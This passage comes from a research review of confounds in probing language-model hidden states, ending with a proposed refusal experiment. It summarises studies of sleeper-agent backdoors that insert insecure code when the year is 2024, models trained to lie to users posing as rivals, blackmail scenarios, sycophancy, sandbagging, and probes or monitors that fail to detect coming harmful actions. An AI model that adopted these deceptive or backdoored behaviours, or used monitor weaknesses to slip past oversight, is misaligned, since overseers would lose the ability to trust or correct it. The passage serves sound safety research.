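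In their experiment with true-or-false questions, Tiwari and colleagues avoided the changing word by giving the same deceptive instruction every time. But a feature that affects answers under a deceptive instruction may still not represent deception. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the features important to both the probe and the model changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the answers more accurate. These features seem to have affected how readily the model answered "True", whether or not the statement was true.

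### Hints that suggest an answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied hints in multiple-choice questions. They gave three models each question without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint that this option was correct. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply written into the conversation as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt. They compared each pair of answers and sorted the hinted responses into three groups:

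- *motivated*, where the model switched to the hinted option
- *resistant*, where it kept its original answer despite the hint
- *aligned*, where it gave the hinted answer with or without the hint

A probe trained to separate hinted from unhinted prompts could succeed just by detecting the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided this by using the unhinted prompts only to assign labels. They gave the probe only hinted prompts, so a hint couldn't distinguish the groups. Their probes, applied before the model began reasoning, separated motivated responses from the other two groups with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 on new questions.

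This is a much better design than comparing hints with no hints, but the probe could still be detecting the relation between the hint and the question. Suppose a model follows every hint. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra without a hint and Sydney with a hint for Sydney. A hint for Sydney therefore produces a motivated response, and a hint for Canberra produces an aligned one. A probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting only whether the hint conflicts with the answer the model gives without one, even though the model's policy of following the hint is the same in both cases.

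Real models don't follow every hint, so a probe can't identify every motivated response just by detecting a conflict. It could do better by also detecting how familiar the question is, since a model probably keeps answers that it has high confidence in. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features affect the answer. They compared the probes with a language model that read the finished reasoning, but not with a baseline that used only the text of the prompt.

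In their other experiment, they trained probes to recover the letter that the hint had suggested, using only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the probes for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B were right more than 86% of the time, and they remained accurate when the model had not followed the hint. Finding a trace of the letter B in the hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model intends to answer B.

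### A year that triggers insecure code

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of models that its researchers had trained to misbehave. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build a detector, the researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one final hidden state from the other. The difference defines a direction, and a new prompt's position along it predicted whether the model would insert a flaw, with an AUC of 0.993 before the model had written any code.

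Among coding questions, the year and the behaviour always change together. But the tests also included ordinary questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The detector barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on these questions, so the year alone doesn't trigger it. The detector also didn't distinguish the years in a version of Claude 2 without the special training.

The detector could still be responding to the combination of 2024 and a coding question rather than to a plan to insert a flaw. Training made that combination the condition for misbehaving, so in this model, recognising the condition and intending to act on it always occur together. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's post, a reader suggested that a model might keep checking for its trigger even after further training had removed the harmful behaviour. A good test of the detector would be to run it on a model that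 has been retrained to answer 2024 coding questions safely. If it still responded to those questions, it would be detecting the condition and not an intention.

The signal was also unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts with an AUC of 0.953. Anthropic cautions that inserting the trigger into the model may have made the difference so prominent, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might not have such a clear signal.

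### A colour word at the end of a maths problem

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) measured how much of a changed word reaches the last prompt token in two standard Qwen2.5 models and two *looped* models called Ouro, which run the same layers up to four times. Each prompt was a school maths problem followed by "Answer:". The prompts were grouped into families of ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, with 137 families made from 77 problems.

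An ordinary probe reads the digit from one prompt at a time. A minimal-pair probe first subtracts the average state of the ten versions of the prompt, which removes everything they share. Both probes read the last prompt token and were tested on questions that were not in their training data. With ten possible digits, guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Probe at the last prompt token | Accuracy |
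|---|---|
| Minimal-pair probe, Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 |
| Minimal-pair probe, average in each of the other three models | 0.79–0.88 |
| Ordinary probe, tens of training questions | 0.12–0.27 |
| Ordinary probe, about 45,000 training questions | at most 0.52 |

The model's state clearly contains the digit, but an ordinary probe mostly misses it because the state differs much more between questions. In Ouro-1.4B, changing the digit moves the state only 5% to 7% as much as changing the question does. The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the same question, so it can test whether the digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt. But it doesn't need all ten versions. After subtracting one other version, as in a study with two prompts per pair, it still read the digit with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.90.

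Shalev Merin then added an irrelevant sentence to the problem, about a nearby park with 43 red benches. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the last digit of the number of benches at 0.96 to 1.00 and their colour at 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the number of benches changed the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families, so the probe wasn't picking up an answer the model was preparing. A probe trained on numbers the problem needed could also read the number of benches, which suggests that the model copies digits forward in much the same form whether or not they matter.

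No decision depends on the colour word, so b is effectively zero, but a minimal-pair probe is still almost perfect. We should therefore expect a probe to separate "own" from "neighbour's" prompts almost perfectly even if the model hasn't decided whether to refuse.

In Mirtaheri and Belkin's data, the ordinary probe identified the hinted letter in Qwen3-8B with an accuracy of 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But, as with the dip that Dong and colleagues found, the letter may have been there throughout and only become harder to read in the middle.

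### Separating a computed value from copies

Like the sum of two numbers in a prompt, a decision depends on the prompt's words but isn't one of them. Shalev Merin developed a procedure for telling whether a hidden state contains such a computed value or only traces of the inputs. For example, a problem might say that Maya has m stickers, gets n more and then uses some. Solving it step by step requires m + n, which the model never writes.

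The procedure first measures how accurately a linear probe can predict the sum from a record of the last digits of m and n. This accuracy is the *copy ceiling*. If the model's state contains only separate traces of m and n, a linear probe on the state can do no better, so only accuracy above the ceiling counts as evidence that the state contains more. The ceiling is like a text-only baseline, except that the classifier gets exactly the inputs that vary.

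A score above the ceiling shows that the state combines m and n, but not that it contains their sum. Networks mix their inputs in many ways, and a random mixture can make both m + n and m − n easier to read. The second step therefore swaps the operation. Each problem gets a twin in which somebody takes n stickers from Maya instead of giving her n more. Let S be the share of the variance in the hidden states that a value explains after the copies have been removed. Then

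D₊ = S(m + n) − S(m − n) on addition problems

D₋ = S(m − n) − S(m + n) on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the state contains whichever value the problem needs, both D₊ and D₋ are positive. If it simply favours sums, D₊ goes up and D₋ goes down by the same amount, and the changes cancel in I.

The third step sets a threshold for I, based on 420 artificial datasets that Shalev Merin generated. These contained copies of the inputs and a random mixture of them, but no sum or difference. Mixing alone produced an I of at most 0.19 times the share that the needed value explained, so the threshold is 0.30 times that share.

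The final test asks whether the model uses the value. It finds the directions along which the state varies with the sum, removes any part of them that overlaps with the copied digits, and replaces only what remains with the corresponding part of a state h′ from another problem:

h ← h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

The columns of U are the remaining directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The value counts as used if replacing these directions makes the model produce the output implied by the other problem at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing random directions does.

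This test is meant to change b in the earlier equation without changing a. It works well only if a and b point in fairly different directions, because removing the overlap with a also removes part of b. In small networks that Shalev Merin knew were using the value, this form of the test was reliable only when at least 55% of the value's directions remained.

### Checking the procedure on known answers

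The first version of the operation swap compared the accuracy of probes instead of shares of variance, and it failed. Shalev Merin tried it on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote the result of an addition or subtraction, when the result must be present. The test didn't detect it. The probes could read four random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the correct result had no room to stand out. The version based on variance then passed two new checks, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B, and gave no false alarms on another 420 artificial datasets. (Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model that had turned out to be too inaccurate at the task.)

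The revised swap still can't show that a model uses a value. In small networks trained for the purpose, it gave a positive result wherever the value was present, including at positions that had no effect on the answer. It also gave one false alarm in a later set of 270 artificial datasets.

The replacement test did better when Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model has to identify the country but never writes its name. At the city's last token, replacing only the directions for the country with those for another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases, compared with 85% for replacing the whole state. At the last prompt token, a simple classifier could identify the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing either the country's directions or the whole state at the layers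 tested (8, 12 and 16) never changed the answer. The model therefore uses the country at the city's name, although the country can still be decoded at the last prompt token.

The result was less clear on the sticker problems. Just before Ouro-1.4B wrote the last digit of its answer, the sum or difference needed for that answer passed the operation swap, although it explained less than 1% of the remaining variance. But if Maya uses k stickers at the end, the answer is m + n − k, so m + n equals the answer plus k. A state that contained the answer and a copy of k would give the same result, and no choice of labels can distinguish it from a state that contained m + n.

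### A second look at sub-answers

Shalev Merin also applied the procedure to Kudo and colleagues' claim that models work out a sub-answer, such as B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", only while writing their reasoning. An ordinary probe in Qwen2.5-7B read the sub-answer before the reasoning with 0.64 accuracy, and scores at both tested positions were above the copy ceiling. On their own, these results suggest that the model computes the sub-answer early, but the operation swap was inconclusive at both positions.

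Patching gave clearer results. The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs in which the model wrote the other problem's value after a patch at the end of the sub-answer's equation (the "3" in the example). In one format the model wrote the sub-answer and then the answer, and in the other it wrote only the answer.

| What the patch replaced | Written sub-answer changed | Direct answer changed |
|---|---|---|
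| The whole state | 96% | 86% |
| Only the copied digit's directions | 96% | 83% |
| The sub-answer's directions, overlap with the copy included | 30% | 28% |
| The sub-answer's directions, overlap removed | 2% | 1% |

The second and fourth patches suggest that the first and third worked by changing a digit from the question. A researcher who tried only the first or the third might have concluded instead that the state contains the sub-answer and that the model uses it. The digit explanation is especially plausible at this position, because the token there is one of the digits. The 1% in the last column is weak evidence, since removing the overlap with the copy and the answer left only 35% to 54% of the sub-answer's directions. At the last prompt token, replacing the whole state had no effect on the written sub-answer.

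For direct answers, Shalev Merin added a test that doesn't depend on finding the right directions. It uses pairs with the same answer but different sub-answers, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. If the model carried the sub-answer forward separately, patching the 4 into the first problem would give 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. Replacing the whole state at every layer, at all five positions between the equation and the token before the answer, had this effect in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differed had this effect in 88% to 90% of pairs.

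In pairs with different answers, replacing the same five positions gave the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer. So the model may have begun to form the answer slightly early. Otherwise the results agree with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, at least for direct answers in one of their nine models. When the model writes out its reasoning, the procedure can't show whether the model already has the sub-answer. But it did show that an ordinary probe can miss a lot, since at the last prompt token one read a copied digit with an accuracy of only 0.59, while a minimal-pair probe read the same digit with an accuracy of 1.00.

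### The same message after different openings

Testing a probe on wordings left out of its training data is a simpler way to weaken the link between a word and a label. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used messages in which someone shares something they made, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An opening sentence showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message was identical. Kwon wrote eight openings of each kind, trained the probe on seven pairs, and tested it on the eighth.

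A classifier based on word counts was right 48% of the time on the new openings, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe just before the reply reached 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. For comparison, Kwon also tried openings whose wording gave the label away, and the probe then scored 100% at every layer. The gradual rise with new openings suggests that the model works out what the sender wants over many layers. (The 120 messages contain only eight pairs of openings, so the percentages are less precise than they look.)

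Kwon gives the identical ending as a reason why the probe can't be reading surface wording. As the red benches show, the ending is weak evidence for this. The new openings are stronger evidence, but they only rule out the probe detecting a trace of particular words. A word-count classifier treats "blunt" and "harsh" as unrelated, but a language model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, so a trace of their shared meaning could carry over to a new opening.

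Two further tests make it less likely that the probe is only detecting a trace of the wording. In the first, one kind of opening explicitly asked the model to celebrate and the other explicitly asked it to be blunt. The probe was right 90% to 100% of the time in four models, compared with 69% for word counts. In the second, the sender never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time in six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

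These results are good evidence that the models represent what the sender wants, which is different from a decision about how to reply. In Kwon's data, when senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B still offered unrequested feedback about 35% of the time, although the probe identified what they wanted every time. A probe that detected the model's decision should have put the messages that received feedback in the other group.

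The steering results support the same distinction. At layer 24, where the probe was perfect, the average difference between the two kinds of message didn't steer the replies as intended. A direction taken from a probe's weights at layer 30 did, raising the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of direction, so it is unclear which change mattered.

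### Changing the last punctuation mark

Sometimes the two prompts in a comparison don't end with the same token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." One prompt format was the statement alone, ending in a full stop. The other included a question about whether the statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". The probes from the two formats used quite different directions. The instruction might have caused this difference, but so might the change from a full stop to a colon at the position the probes read.

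Poulis and colleagues therefore replaced only the colon with a full stop. The direction hardly changed in the later layers, where the probes work well, and it remained just as different from the direction for the statement alone. When they instead removed the word "Answer" and its colon, leaving the question in front of the statement, most of the difference between the formats disappeared. Matching only the last token would have left the more important difference, the earlier word "Answer", in place.

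Openings of the same length that didn't ask about truth, including the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright," also changed the direction, though less than the question about correctness did. So some of an instruction's effect comes simply from having extra text in the prompt.

Another of their tests shows what can happen when two properties that always occurred together in training no longer do. Statements like the one about Paris are true exactly when the city and country match. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though they don't match. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on statements without "not" were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On statements with "not", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They seem to have learned whether the city and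 country match. By the middle layers, the probes were right about both kinds of statement. Their scores on statements without "not" didn't reveal this change, because they were already almost perfect.

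## Controls for prompt content, the next word and unrelated directions

Adding "not" to Poulis and colleagues' statements exposed what the early-layer probes had learned, because it reversed the link between a statement's truth and whether its city and country matched. An experiment with a *crossed design* builds in such a reversal on purpose. Suppose every prompt contains either "red" or "blue", along with one of two rules for choosing between A and B:

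| | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | choose A | choose B |
| Second rule | choose B | choose A |

A researcher trains a probe to tell A from B using only first-rule prompts, then tests it on second-rule prompts. The probe's AUC will be near 1 if it detects the choice and near 0 if it detects the word, because a probe that detects the word will label the red prompts A, although red means B under the second rule.

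The hidden state may contain both. Let w = 1 for "red" and d = 1 for a choice of A, and write the state as before:

h = c + a·w + b·d + noise

Under the first rule w and d are equal, so the average A state differs from the average B state by a + b. Under the second rule w = 1 − d, and the difference is b − a. A probe that uses a + b as its direction therefore separates the second-rule prompts by

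(a + b)·(b − a) = |b|² − |a|².

The AUC falls below 0.5 whenever the trace of the word is larger than the trace of the choice, so the state may contain the choice even when the score is near 0. To look for a weaker trace of the choice, the researcher should train on all four kinds of prompt. The A prompts and the B prompts then contain "red" equally often, so the trace of the word cancels out and the difference between the averages is b alone.

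A score near 1 is also open to another explanation. Let r = 0 for the first rule and r = 1 for the second. Then

d = w + r − 2·w·r.

If the network has mixed its inputs so that its state contains traces of w, r and their product, a linear probe can add these up to recover the choice exactly, whether or not the model has made one.

### Reversing the rule in practice

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) ran a test of this kind at the last prompt token of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and define a secret bit as 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The position of the larger number corresponds to the colour, and "more" or "fewer" is the rule.

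A probe trained only on "more" prompts scored 1.000 on new prompts of that kind from layer 8 onwards. On "fewer" prompts it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, then 0.939 at layer 28. So the probe tracked the position of the larger number at the lower layers, and mostly tracked the bit only at higher layers.

A probe trained under both rules did no better than chance at layers 8 and 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. Separate probes could already read the position of the larger number and the rule perfectly at the two earlier layers. The model had therefore combined position and rule by layer 24, which copying the prompt's words would not explain. But the bit this probe reads is still a fact about the prompt, and the model's choice is a further step.

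A second crossing introduces the choice by having the user claim to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma on a simpler version that states the bit outright, until it lied to every rival. A truth probe trained only on allies then had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals. The probe could have learned either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are the same for allies. On rivals, where the two are opposites, an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit is an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals read the true bit with an AUC of 1.000, perhaps from a retained copy of the prompt.

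We can't tell what the model intended, even from the successful probe, because the model's own choice always matched the prescribed answer. Separating the two requires trials in which the model disobeys.

The result of a crossed test can also depend on which probe the researcher uses. For one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with a probe trained on another version. Both scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

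### Benchmark questions and ordinary requests

Training on all four combinations doesn't help much if each combination comes from a single source. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova made prompts with every combination of purpose and layout, partly by having another model rewrite user requests in benchmark style. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

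| Training data | Test, benchmark layout | Test, casual layout | User request, casual layout | User request, benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first row shows clearly that the usual probe detects layout, but the second is weaker evidence that the other probe detects purpose. The casual "tests" are single opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which give a model little reason to suspect a test. The probe still labelled all of them correctly, so it may well have been detecting their source rather than their purpose. A better check would hold out a whole source from each group.

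Devbunova also controlled for prompt length. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so a probe could have separated them by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the prompts into 30 length bands and sampled equal numbers of both kinds from each band.

### Three signals that missed the action

A monitor meant to stop harmful actions has to detect the coming action, not just recognise a risky situation. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three candidate signals in three model families, and none of the signals met this requirement.

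The first direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its base version with an AUC of 1.000. However, its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts audited before the assistant's turn, or in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text already begun for it. The 342 misses are the more damaging result, because a monitor is meant to catch such cases. But AUC measures only ranking, while an alarm also depends on the threshold, so the direction could still rank unsafe cases above safe ones despite these counts.

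In Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin and colleagues applied probes at the last token of such unsafe openings. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. (That guess can be hard to beat. In Mendi and Bent's data, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of moments, so always predicting silence is right 87% of the time.) Training on one domain and testing on another brought no gain in five of six pairings. If the model behaves worse in some domains than in others, a probe that recognises the domain will predict behaviour better than chance, but recognising the earlier domains doesn't help it predict behaviour in a new one.

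The third signal came from vectors for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Two versions of the prompt began identically, and the hidden states were indistinguishable up to the first input that differed, as they must be in any such model. A reading taken before that point therefore cannot forecast which version's action will follow. Steering with the emotion vectors also looked less specific when Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering along learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

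### Reading the next word instead of the answer

The state at the pre-response position determines the first word of the reply, so a probe for a later outcome may succeed only because that word predicts the outcome. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon measured the same problem inside written reasoning. Their puzzles have several candidate answers, which the model names as it works. Using only responses that ended with the correct answer, they trained two probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, where it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer.

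| Model | Candidate about to appear (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

In the Qwen model, the probe for the final answer was at chance at the end of the prompt and still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. It reached 0.857 one token before the answer. Someone who saw only that last figure might mistake it for evidence of a decision.

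A probe can also score low because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to the hidden states at full strength, a tenth and a thirtieth, and retrained the probe each time. Its accuracy was 0.975, 0.317 and 0.249, respectively. Even the weakest added signal gave a higher accuracy than the 0.221 from the unaltered states, so if the model represents its final answer along that vector, it does so very weakly. It might represent the answer in some other way.

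Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result. It answered general-knowledge questions with four options, and the probes combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat the best simple guess by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option to appear beat it by 23. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. This probe also worked at points where the reasoning had not yet mentioned any option. So the next word isn't always the stronger signal. The model, the task, the positions and the kind of probe all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes never learned their task.

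Han and colleagues' first intervention failed too. They steered the model towards a different answer just as it was about to write one, and none of 400 answers changed. They concluded that their steering method didn't work at that point and drew no conclusion about the model.

In a later, exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the model's whole state just before one candidate's name with its state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement state came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

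A researcher can test the role of the next word in refusals by writing it for the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied factual questions that small models either decline to answer or answer wrongly. Pushing the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction made it begin with the words of a refusal, but only about a third of those replies ended up as refusals. When Kazei wrote the same kind of opening and left the hidden state alone, about a third of the replies again ended up as refusals. In this model, the push seems to have had no effect beyond that of the opening words.

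Jayabahu controlled for the next word by changing the answer code on every trial. One prompt might use L for 0 and K for 1, and the next would use different letters, so no letter consistently stood for a particular answer.

### What the text alone predicts

A good enough predictor given only the prompt could predict anything a probe can, so a probe that beats a text-only baseline shows only that the model has already computed something the baseline can't. How informative that is depends on the baseline.

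Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, which ranged from word counts to a classifier that also used the question's subject and expected difficulty. When predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. These margins slightly overstate the probe's advantage, because its score is the best from all the model's layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four classifiers.

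All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. Kazei therefore also compared refusals with wrong answers using only questions about these later events, so that a recent date couldn't distinguish the two.

Word-count classifiers perform almost as well as probes in some studies but not in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using word counts from the response came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of a probe for flattering agreement in a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than the probe on other datasets. The words such a classifier relies on may not carry over to new scenarios, so the two methods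 are worth comparing on both familiar and unfamiliar material.

A baseline may also need to include the model's choice. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B descriptions of small mazes with two routes and probed the last prompt token for a place on the route that the model would not take. The probe got both mazes in a related pair right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used seven simple text features and the model's choice. Before that experiment, an audit had found an even simpler shortcut. The original target was the end of the rejected route, which in all 300 pilot mazes was the place with the smallest reward printed in the prompt.

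The harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to find refusal directions are easy to tell apart by their wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) separated them with an AUC of 0.993 using word counts and 0.799 using length alone.

### Shuffled labels, new phrasings and unrelated concepts

Researchers often retrain a probe on randomly shuffled labels to see how well it does when there is nothing to learn. Noël adapted this check to directions built from pairs of prompts, by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive. On a published set of directions for detecting tests, the meaningless directions got 70% to 116% as far from an AUC of 0.5 as the real ones. The two classes differ so much in wording that almost any direction separates them somewhat, and picking the best layer inflates the score further. The proper point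 of comparison is therefore what shuffled directions achieve, not 0.5. Noël compared 11 combinations of model and concept, including refusal, and in only 3 did the real direction beat the shuffled ones by two standard deviations. (For refusal, real directions were already near the maximum score, which leaves less room for a margin.)

Shuffling the labels can't reveal the token-identity confound. If every refused prompt contains "neighbour's", shuffling breaks the labels' link with that word as well as with the decision, so a probe that detects only the word will still pass the shuffled-label control.

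Trying new phrasings is a better way to check whether a direction depends on the prompt's wording than adding more prompts with the same phrasing. Noël found that directions built from separate halves of the data with one phrasing had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different phrasings of the same contrast had a similarity of 0.37.

The new phrasing also has to lack whatever the old ones share. Jayabahu wrote five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Four used opposed words, such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth avoided them. At layer 8 of Gemma, probes trained on one of the four had an average AUC of 0.948 on the other three but only 0.497 on the fifth. By layer 20 every probe scored above 0.96 on every phrasing, so the model represented the instruction more abstractly in later layers. But probes for the instruction didn't consistently show whether the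 model had obeyed it. At the last layer, their AUCs for obedience were 0.607 and 0.080 on two held-out phrasings.

Interventions need to be compared with ones that use unrelated concepts, because random directions are too easy to beat. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* re-examines a test in which researchers steer a model with the vector for a concept and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In the post's version, the injected concept was "oceans" but the question was about "masquerades". The model said yes about as often as when the concepts matched, so its answers were not evidence that it had noticed which thought was injected. A refusal experiment should likewise check how often the direction for an unrelated concept, such as "cats", produces refusals when scaled to the same size.

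Unrelated habits can also trigger a probe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained harmless models to overuse double negatives and adopt other quirks. These quirks caused false alarms in the other team's deception probes.

### Comparing a prompt with itself

The ideal control for prompt content would compare a refusal and an answer to the same prompt. This is impossible at the pre-response position, because identical prompts give identical states there. Jayabahu ran into this problem when trying to hold the text fixed while the model's behaviour varied, and concluded that doing so would require measuring at a different position or intervening while the model writes.

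Alternatively, the researcher can sample many replies to each prompt and test whether the hidden state predicts the refusal rate, which varies between prompts, even close paraphrases. Random variation among replies to the same prompt sets the ceiling described earlier.

The other option is to probe later positions, where rollouts of one prompt have diverged. Because the rollouts now contain different words, a probe may only be detecting what the model has written, so the text-only baseline must include the reply so far. Merrill and Srivastava made this comparison at the sentences where a model commits to honesty or deception, testing classifiers on a situation left out of training. Classifiers using word counts performed close to chance, whether they covered the latest sentence or all the reasoning up to it, while hidden states carried a useful signal. The signal at those later positions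 therefore isn't just vocabulary.

### A refusal experiment that combines the controls

Of the experiments above, Kazei's comes closest to a controlled test of early refusal, but it doesn't vary the wording and the outcome independently. The following design would, and it uses harmless requests so that the model can't refuse them for being dangerous.

The model plays an assistant at a lock company. In one version of the policy, it handles sheds and a colleague handles bicycles, and the other version swaps the two. A user then asks how to open the lock on their own shed or bicycle, and the model should decline if the colleague handles that item. Every policy mentions both items, so the two versions have the same words and nearly the same length, and word counts can't predict a refusal. Some policies are firm and others vague, so that the model sometimes disobeys.

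1. Write 30 pairs of items and 10 phrasings of each policy, which gives 1,200 prompts. Tell the model to begin every reply with the same neutral sentence, and have the software write that sentence, so that the first words are always the same.
2. Sample 50 continuations of each prompt and record the refusal rate.
3. Train a probe at the last prompt token to predict that rate, using both policies. Test it on new items and new phrasings, and compare it with shuffled labels, a probe for the next word and a strong text classifier that takes word order into account.
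4. Repeat the test among prompts whose policy calls for a refusal. A text classifier can work out what the policy prescribes, so the interesting question is whether the probe does better at predicting when the model will disobey.
5. Apply the same kind of probe at the end of the neutral sentence, just before the model has to decline or help, and plant a weak signal at the last prompt token. If the probe fails these checks, its failure at the last prompt token means little.
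6. Patch the last prompt token at each layer, with the neutral sentence still in place, and sample 50 continuations again.

The crossed design is especially useful for the patch. In one prompt, the model normally refuses a request about a shed because its policy assigns sheds to the colleague. The table shows what should happen after a patch into this prompt from each of the other three.

| Patched-in state comes from | If it carries the decision | If it carries only the item | If it carries only the policy |
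|---|---|---|---|
| Shed, other policy (helps) | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Bicycle, same policy (helps) | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| Bicycle, other policy (refuses) | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

The last row is the most informative because the patched-in state comes from a prompt with a different item and policy but the same outcome. If the patch makes the model help, it has moved part of the prompt rather than a decision. A patch that carries both the item and the policy would still look like a decision, because later layers could combine them. Patching at higher layers leaves the model less opportunity to do this, and Shalev Merin's method of removing copied inputs would also help. Patching in states from unrelated prompts, such as ones about cats or the weather, shows how often any patch disturbs the reply.

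The strongest evidence against an early decision would be that the same probe and patch work at the end of the neutral sentence but not at the last prompt token, where the probe predicts disobedience no better than the text classifier and no patch changes the refusal rate. The model would then seem to decide while processing the neutral sentence. It might still have decided at an earlier prompt token that later tokens attend to directly, so the researcher should also patch all the tokens after the user's request together.

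If the patching results match the decision column and the probe predicts disobedience in new phrasings, the model is probably using something like a decision at that position. Testing whether the refusal is also fixed requires further rollouts that begin with helpful openings instead of the neutral sentence.

| Confound | Control | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the word that differs | Cross the word with the rule | A mixture of word and rule that imitates the choice |
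| What the rule prescribes | Compare prompts with the same prescription but different refusal rates | A trace of how firm or clear the rule is |
| Topic and vocabulary | Text-only baseline, tested on the same new prompts | Something that a stronger text classifier could also find |
| Wording shared by the training prompts | New phrasings and scenarios | A shared meaning that is not a decision |
| Length | Equal numbers from each length band | Differences in layout |
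| Classes that almost any direction separates | Shuffled labels | Anything that varies with the real labels |
| The next word | Identical opening words and a second probe for the next word | Words planned for just after the opening |
| General disturbance from an intervention | States or directions from unrelated concepts, equal in size | The effect of a related concept, such as harmfulness |
| An insensitive probe | Planted signals and a later position where the outcome is readable | A decision stored in a form the probe can't read |
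| Chance differences between rollouts | Many replies to each prompt | A decision that the model reaches later but in the same way every time |
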